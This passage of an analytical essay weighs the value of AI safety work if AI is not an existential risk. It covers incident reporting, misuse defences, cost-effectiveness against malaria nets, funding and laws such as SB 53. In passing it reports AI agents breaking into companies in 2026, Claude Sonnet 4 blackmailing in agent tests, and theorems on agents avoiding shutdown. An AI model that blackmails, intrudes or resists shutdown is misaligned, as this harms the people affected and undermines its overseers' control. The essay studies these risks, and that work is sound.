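With incident reporting, there is little doubt about *b*, because the reports are about lesser failures. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, which lets airlines learn without waiting for a crash. The AI version would have an agreed way of classifying causes. There is more doubt about *a*, since a record of small failures may teach people little about a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always progressed in small steps, with early aircraft inspections developing over decades into strict rules. That history is encouraging only for dangers that people can survive and learn from.

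Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar also reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce harm. If these papers are typical, carry-over is hardly an issue for most AI safety research, because most of it was never about extinction. But they may not be typical of the work doubters have in mind. For example, Anthropic published the studies by Kutasov and Chen on a company blog, so a review of peer-reviewed papers would miss them.

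### Defences against misuse, and refuges

People who set out to destroy the world usually fall far short. Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. The cult had scientifically trained followers and programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, although according to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million.

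Nielsen worries that AI will make such groups more competent. If it does, most of their attacks will probably still fail to kill everyone, but a few may kill thousands or millions. Defences designed to prevent human extinction would therefore mostly prevent smaller massacres. Nielsen lists several such defences, including screening orders for viral genetic sequences and controlling the equipment that makes them. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

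Suppose misuse accounts for 80% of *M*, or 40 million expected deaths, and screening would prevent 5% of them. Then *b* is 4%, and if *p* is zero, the gain is 2 million lives. Whether 5% is realistic depends on how much of the misuse is biological and how many suppliers take part, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

Safeguards inside a model are easier to bypass once people can download it. Anthropic has studied a way to confine knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses to separate modules of a language model, which the company could switch on for some users and off for others. If a company left the dangerous modules out of the downloadable version, this safeguard might be harder to bypass than training the model to refuse, because the model would lack the knowledge.

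Refuges achieve very little if AI is not an existential risk. If a shelter holds 10,000 people and a disaster kills an eighth of humanity, the shelter saves about 1,250 of them, assuming they would otherwise have faced the same risk as everyone else. Its main value is that survivors could rebuild after everyone else had died, so someone who thinks AI poses no existential risk should pay for a refuge only if it protects against another existential threat, such as an engineered pandemic.

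If AI is not an existential risk, plans for shutting down a superintelligent system that has escaped human control have no use when they involve measures too drastic for any smaller emergency. A plan to isolate a misbehaving agent from the internet within minutes would still be useful, and companies could have used one in 2026.

### Whether one programme can serve both aims well

The conclusion that AI safety work is valuable even if AI is not an existential risk is convenient for the people who do that work. Effective altruists call this kind of convenience "suspicious convergence". The best way to achieve one aim is seldom the best way to achieve a different one, so someone who claims that one project is best for both may simply be attached to the project. Closing a coal power station cuts both air pollution and carbon emissions, but taking the sulphur out of diesel fuel makes the air much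 cleaner and does very little for the climate. Similarly, searches for large asteroids missed most of the small ones.

This is a good reason to be wary of claims that work on extinction is also the best way to prevent lesser harms. The fourth premise needs only the weaker claim that *b* is above zero, which is not suspicious. Similarly, fast runners can usually throw further than average, even though the fastest runner is almost never the best thrower.

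However, a doubter who accepts the weaker claim should usually still change what they fund. For example, one programme might aim to prevent extinction, with *a* and *b* both 1%, while another aims to prevent lesser harms, with *a* at 0.2% and *b* at 3%. If *p* is zero, the first saves 500,000 lives and the second 1.5 million. If they cost the same, the second is better for anyone who puts *p* below about 1.5% and counts only people now alive. Funders who become convinced that AI is not an existential risk, but conclude that all their existing grants are still the best available, have good reason to check that conclusion for bias.

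### Whether preventing small failures makes later ones worse

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety work may do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall. It only lets her climb higher first, so she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

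Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not do it.

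It follows that we should not provide safety measures. If that is right, *b* is negative for any work that delays the first serious failure.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, partly because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also argue that safety takes precision, while a powerful system can do damage more or less at random. If the damage an AI system can do has no limit, safety has to become nearly perfect, which they think is too much to hope for.

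This part of their case is much weaker if AI is not an existential risk. The possible damage then has a limit, and even far from perfect safety measures can be worth having. If the expected toll is 50 million deaths and unreliable safety measures halve it, they save 25 million people. As the paper accepts in a footnote, its argument stops applying once damage has reached its maximum, just as a climber who is already high enough to die in a fall loses nothing more by going higher.

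A limit on damage also affects their argument about mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the damage from a failure. They argue that mitigation may make the timing of failures more variable, and that this is bad when damage grows steeply. Suppose damage grows with the square of time. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But if damage can never exceed 100 units, that average falls to 62.5, so the variability reduces the expected damage.

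Another difficulty is that the argument compares only the first failures. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI causes three disasters, which kill 20,000 people in year 5, 200,000 in year 10 and 2 million in year 15. If the measure prevents the first two, the first disaster to occur is a hundred times as deadly, but 220,000 fewer people die overall.

Cappelen and colleagues recognise this problem. They discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city, and agree that we should save the village if we can do nothing about the others. But they point out that the town might protect itself after seeing the village destroyed. In the example with three AI disasters, the safety measure makes things worse if the first two disasters would have reduced the chance of the third by more than 11%. A reduction of that size isn't absurd, and some of the forecasters on the 2026 panel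 expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules.

The authors are less willing to accept the same reasoning when it counts against their position. If small disasters make people more careful, large ones presumably do too, and a severe first failure might end the dangerous development. They call this hope "somewhat naive", but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

A better answer is that people can learn from failures that kill nobody, as the AI companies did after the 2026 break-ins. A near-miss database like the one Kasirzadeh proposes would share those lessons with other companies. A safety measure that comes with good reporting can prevent the early disasters and keep most of the lessons they would have taught. But if a measure hides failures, by fixing the symptoms so well that nobody looks for the cause, the objection from Cappelen and colleagues may apply. Training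 a model on situations that resemble the test comes close to hiding failures, and Kutasov and colleagues call it risky for that reason.

Some safety work is also quite unlike chalk. For example, the paper does not object to developing antivirals if we know that an AI system will release a dangerous virus, unless this encourages faster AI development.

### Whether alignment work brings the danger forward

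That exception is Nielsen's main concern. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but the method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a race towards superintelligence.

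Nielsen does not want companies to build unaligned AI. He thinks alignment is one part of making AI safe, and that people have mistaken it for the whole. He compares them to a swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms would help at first, but if she focused only on her arms, she would end up training as a weightlifter.

His main worry is that AI will help people find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. If such a technology exists, it hardly matters whether AI systems obey their users, because some users will want to build it. People who are sure that AI is not an existential risk have to reject this possibility. But the argument also applies to a recipe that kills a million people, so they still have to consider it when they estimate *b*.

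Suppose dangerous AI systems will be available for 20 years and cause 2.5 million expected deaths a year, which gives the 50 million used above. An alignment technique reduces the yearly toll by 1%, but also makes AI more popular and so brings the dangerous systems forward by six months. The expected toll rises to about 50.7 million, and *b* is about −1.5%. The technique does net harm if it speeds up development by more than about two and a half months. (Someone who shares Barnett's optimism about AI would count the earlier arrival of its benefits in favour of the technique.)

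Defenders of alignment research can reply that it did not speed up development by much, because companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots polite. This may be true, but it also weakens the case for the research. If somebody else would have done the work anyway, the safety it produced would also have come anyway, and *b* is close to zero in both directions.

They could also reply that aligned AI can help with defence. A system that reliably does what people want could look for security flaws before criminals find them, or refuse to help develop technologies that society can't handle. Nielsen would answer that armies and criminals will build or modify systems to serve different aims, and that removing safeguards is easier than creating them. He admits that human institutions have coped with enormous increases in destructive power before, but thinks it would be foolish to rely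 on them to adapt quickly enough this time.

Nielsen says that he wishes he knew what to do instead of alignment work and hopes he is wrong about its effects. He does not estimate how much time the research has saved the companies, and without an estimate we cannot tell whether *b* is positive or negative for alignment research as a whole. It is more likely to be negative for techniques that mainly make a product more useful, and for techniques whose safety benefits disappear when someone retrains the model.

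He suggests that people ask whether their own work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society's ability to govern AI and defend itself. Screening orders for viral sequences clearly builds that ability. So does a public record of incidents, as long as outsiders can use it. A method that makes Claude more trustworthy as an office assistant strengthens the company that sells Claude, even if it also stops Claude from blackmailing anyone.

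## How much priority AI risk deserves

The fifth premise is that work on AI risk compares well with other uses of the same people and money. Few other uses would seem as valuable to someone who expects AI to end humanity, but people without that expectation have to weigh work on AI risk against malaria nets, pandemic preparation and efforts to prevent nuclear war.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

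Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale (how much good it would do to solve them), tractability (how far extra resources would go towards solving them) and neglectedness (how few resources they already have). Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good from solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources from an extra dollar)

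An extra $1 million increases a $10 million field's resources by 10%, but a $1 billion field's by only 0.1%. If the other terms are equal, the money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

Suppose a $10 billion programme prevents 1% of the expected deaths from AI, whether or not AI is existential. As in the earlier gain formula, the toll without the programme is 8 billion if AI is existential and 50 million if it is not. The cost of saving one life is then:

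| Chance that AI is existential | Counting only people now alive | Also counting 10<sup>16</sup> future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,200 | a tenth of a cent |
| 1% | $7,700 | 1 cent |
| 0.1% | $17,000 | 10 cents |
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

By GiveWell's estimates, malaria nets cost very roughly $5,000 per life saved. Someone who counts all those future lives should therefore put AI in a category of its own even if the existential probability is 0.1%, unless they share Thorstad's view that other dangers will probably cut the future short. For someone who counts only people now alive, the cost per life saved through AI work rises gradually as that probability falls, and nets save lives for less money when it is below about 1.9%.

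At zero, the programme costs four times as much per life as nets. It would have to prevent 4% of the lesser harm, instead of 1%, to match them. The earlier example of screening orders for viral sequences reached 4%, and screening would probably cost far less than $10 billion. But nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a catastrophe, so the programme would have to prevent more than 4% to match nets on cost per year of life.

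Yet $20,000 per life is one five-hundredth of the $10 million that American agencies will pay to save a life. Even if the US government counted only American lives, about 4% of the total, the cost would be $500,000 each. A government could reasonably choose AI safety over stricter rules for cars, though a donor who can give anywhere in the world would still choose nets.

### How much money and staff AI safety has

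The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform that makes grants in the field, lists the main private funders. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 but may give $250 million in 2026.

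These totals are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. But the totals leave out what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

The number of people working on AI risk has also grown. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, Garfinkel (2018) guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. Organisations dedicated to AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, around 600 of them in technical research. Many academics do similar work without calling it AI safety.

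If a 1% increase in funding solves the same share of the problem at any level of funding, tripling the money makes each extra dollar do a third as much good. The argument that AI risk is neglected is therefore much weaker than in 2018, and it may weaken further as new philanthropic money arrives. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely main channels for that money. Still, Jones thinks spending 1% of American GDP is justified, and $1.85 billion is less than a hundredth of that.

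Garfinkel reported that about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its main AI fund's published grants that year came to $324 million, up to a third of the total. The organisation also plans to give $1 billion in 2026 to charities that GiveWell recommends. A funder this large can support several causes, but it still has to judge where additional money would do the most good.

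A researcher faces a different choice from a donor. If 1,100 people working on AI safety could prevent 1% of 50 million deaths over a decade, each would prevent about 450. Someone who took an ordinary job instead and gave $50,000 a year to buy malaria nets would save about 100 people over the same decade. But if the researcher costs her funders $300,000 a year, they could have saved 600 people by spending that money on nets. Her choice therefore makes sense mainly if the money would go to AI safety anyway.

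### Competition from nuclear war and pandemics

If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, Ord's 5% chance of one this century implies 250 million expected deaths, five times the 50 million assumed for AI. If both problems were equally tractable, an extra dollar would do as much good on AI as on nuclear risk only if nuclear risk already had five times the resources. Private funders give nuclear risk far less than five times $1.85 billion, although governments spend billions on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

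AI risk and nuclear risk are probably not equally tractable, though. A few governments control nearly all nuclear weapons, and a private donor has little influence over them. Rules for AI are newer, and companies are still deciding how to test and monitor their systems, so a donor may find it easier to have an effect. This is a plausible reason to favour work on AI, but it does not show that AI risk is five times as tractable.

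Work on AI risk partly overlaps with work on pandemics, since screening orders for viral sequences helps against attackers with or without AI. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety careers, also gives grants for new projects. According to Manifund, the ten project ideas it listed in November 2026 were all in biosecurity. A skeptic who thinks engineered pathogens are the worst realistic danger from AI could fund the same projects as someone who has never worried about AI.

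### Large effects and lasting influence

Garfinkel accepts that AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But he argues that a technology can transform the world without anyone at the time having much influence over the result. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well could have done little that would predictably affect the world today. The same is true of the early developers of electricity or the wheel.

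He considers three possible sources of lasting influence. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but a medium-sized war might leave little trace after several generations. Decisions about AI might become permanent, as parts of the US Constitution have lasted for centuries, but few human choices last that long, and people could seldom have predicted which ones would turn out well. Accidents might derail civilisation, but the best-known scenarios assumed that one system would suddenly become far more capable than any other and then receive a simple goal. In practice, developers shape what a system does as it becomes more capable.

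These doubts matter most to longtermists, since someone who cares about people alive today does not need to influence the far future. Nineteenth-century engineers, for example, saved lives by learning to stop steam boilers from exploding, even though this did not change the course of the industrial revolution.

Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about work on AI, partly because so few people did it and partly because he knew of no other cause with a sure effect on the long-term future. But he warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons change. He thought this could be a sign of motivated reasoning.

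Arguing for AI work without appealing to existential risk invites this suspicion, because it gives a new reason for work that many people chose for an older one. New reasons can be legitimate, since evidence changes. In 2018, for example, no AI agent had yet broken into a company's computers on its own. As with suspicious convergence, a fair test is whether people's plans change along with their reasons. By the figures above, someone who counts only people now alive and lowers the probability of existential catastrophe from 10% to zero should think the same programme about 17 times less cost-effective, so the same budget would be hard to defend.

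### How far doubts about AI takeover favour other causes

Thorstad's doubts that AI systems would seize power are one reason to lower that probability. He finds the mathematical arguments for power-seeking no more convincing than the informal ones.

The main mathematical result he criticises is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies that for most possible goals, an agent does better by keeping its options open and so by avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent chooses among five final states, one of which is being shut down. If we shuffle the values of the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest value in only a fifth of the shuffles, so in most of them the agent does better by staying on.

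In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once in Dreamland, the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 95 states and the other choices still have four, about 96% of shuffles favour Dreamland. Either designers could make most agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland, or counting shuffles is little help in predicting what a trained agent will prefer. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Many shuffles of his values favour harming her, but he does not think he was lucky to avoid them.

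This is a good objection to the theorem as evidence about real systems. His evidence that language models understand morality is weaker support for their safety. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. But Claude Sonnet 4, which could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong, misbehaved in 22% of Anthropic's tests of agents.

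Thorstad says that governments and donors have shown unprecedented concern about existential risk from AI, and that such concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. He mentions an international summit in Britain in 2023 and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received the following year. He suggests that doubts about existential risk may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

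For people who count only those now alive, he is right. Lowering the existential probability from 10% to 1% raises the cost of saving a life through AI work from $1,200 to $7,700, which is more than it costs with bed nets. For longtermists, even a 1% chance keeps AI far ahead unless they also accept his other argument, that lasting danger shrinks the future. His objections are to the idea of AI systems seizing power for themselves, so they barely address the danger from people who misuse AI.

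### Urgent harms and the charge of distraction

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. They argued that anything a rogue AI might do is far more likely to be done much earlier by a "rogue human" with AI's help. They also suspected that rules against future systems would strengthen the companies calling for those rules.

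Lazar and colleagues added that most signatories did not behave as if extinction were close, or they would have shut down their data centres. They argued that if runaway AI still required an unpredictable scientific advance, people should first deal with the harms they could already study. They wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and also prepare society for new ones.

The point about rogue humans is strong, and a doubter can accept it in full. Urgency is a less reliable guide, because work on some distant dangers has to start early, as with a mission to deflect an asteroid. The division between present and future systems has also become less clear since 2023. The agents that broke into companies in 2026 were existing systems, so keeping agents under control is now urgent by Lazar and colleagues' standard.

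Work on present harms may even appeal to longtermists. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems could magnify other existential risks through their social and political effects. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

Some critics make the stronger claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Nature*'s editors called such talk fearmongering in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the claim into four supposed effects of this talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians writing laws about the future.

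They find little evidence for any of these. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives had power over policy before the debate began. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", but acknowledge that the two concerns sometimes compete. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing about extinction.

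One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Part of the evidence is also out of date, because California passed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025 and politicians are no longer an example of people who ignore future dangers. The law also does not show that they neglected present dangers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge that such narratives distract the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total, all from the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how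 likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their belief that AI could cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. But in the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

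This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people indifferent to bias or misinformation. But participants in the experiments could rate all of these risks highly, without having to choose between them as a funder with limited money does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

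### Harm that the law already covers

Lawmakers have acted on AI risk without agreement about whether AI could cause extinction. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model (one of the most advanced) contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

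New York's legislature originally set the harm threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as a disaster that causes fifty deaths. Even SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024 and which Thorstad describes as aimed largely at existential risks, applied to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. So a legislator who thinks AI cannot cause extinction can consistently vote for such laws. The loss-of-control work that some people do because they fear extinction also helps companies comply with them.

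But a harm can justify a law without being a priority for scarce money. A disaster that killed 50 people, for example, would equal about eleven hours of deaths on American roads. SB 53 costs the public little because developers do most of the work, whereas a donor who pays for AI safety can't spend that money on something else. The laws also affect how much a donation can achieve. Once a company has to report serious incidents, a charity that persuades it to do so achieves nothing extra, though outside experts who check the reports may achieve more than before.

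### Which work gains priority and which loses it

As the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI falls, nearly all AI safety work loses some of its value, because part of its benefit is reducing the risk of extinction. Work that also prevents lesser harms loses less of its value, so its priority rises relative to other safety work.

| Kind of work | Priority among AI projects as the existential probability falls | Reason |
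|---|---|---|
| Repairing software, protecting power grids and planning for recovery | Rises | It limits the damage from many kinds of attack and accident |
| Screening orders for viral sequences | Rises | Most attacks it stops would have killed far fewer than everyone |
| Reporting incidents and monitoring AI agents | Rises | Small failures are common enough to learn from |
| Preventing governments from using AI to seize or entrench power | Rises, for those who count more than deaths | Obedient systems are enough to cause the harm |
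| Protecting models from theft | Changes little | Thieves could misuse a model on any scale |
| Making current models behave well | Depends on the project | Companies have commercial reasons to do some of it anyway |
| Theories of how to control a superintelligence, and refuges | Falls to almost nothing | They do little in a disaster that most people survive |
| A long general slowdown of AI | Falls, and may do net harm | It delays medical benefits, as Barnett argues |

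Several kinds of work that rise in priority build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, aligning the leading companies' models cannot be enough, because attackers can use other models. They also expect institutions to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, which would make work on those institutions more valuable.

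Whether resilience is as neglected as claimed depends on what counts as resilience work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have founded an organisation that will work on it, so they have some interest in the claim. The OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, about an eighth of the 2026 total from private funders, comes from a resilience programme that covers biology, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Companies and governments also spend heavily on ordinary cybersecurity, which Manifund does not count. An extra dollar probably does more good where AI has created a new weakness that nobody is yet responsible for, such as failures when many AI agents interact.

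*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives more examples of problems that better alignment of a single model would not solve. Agents that share computing power may together use it up, and a system that is legal in one country may cause harm in another where it is illegal. The paper calls for developers and institutions to monitor the actual effects of AI and respond quickly.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends research on resilience, particularly where prevention is difficult. The aims of this research include preparing for biological, chemical and cyber threats, teaching people to recognise manipulation and helping institutions recover from disruption. The paper suggests that dealing with the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model will prepare people for the next generation of threats. This gives people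 who still fear extinction a reason to support the work too, though practice against survivable attacks may be of little use against a superintelligence.

Current funding only partly fits the doubter's ranking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $63 million in grants in 2026, directs most of its money to existential risk from AI. The priorities of its original funder, Jaan Tallinn, include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI. A doubter would drop a speed limit that delayed medicines for years but might keep the liability laws, because companies that must pay for the harm their systems cause have a reason to prevent small disasters as well as large ones.
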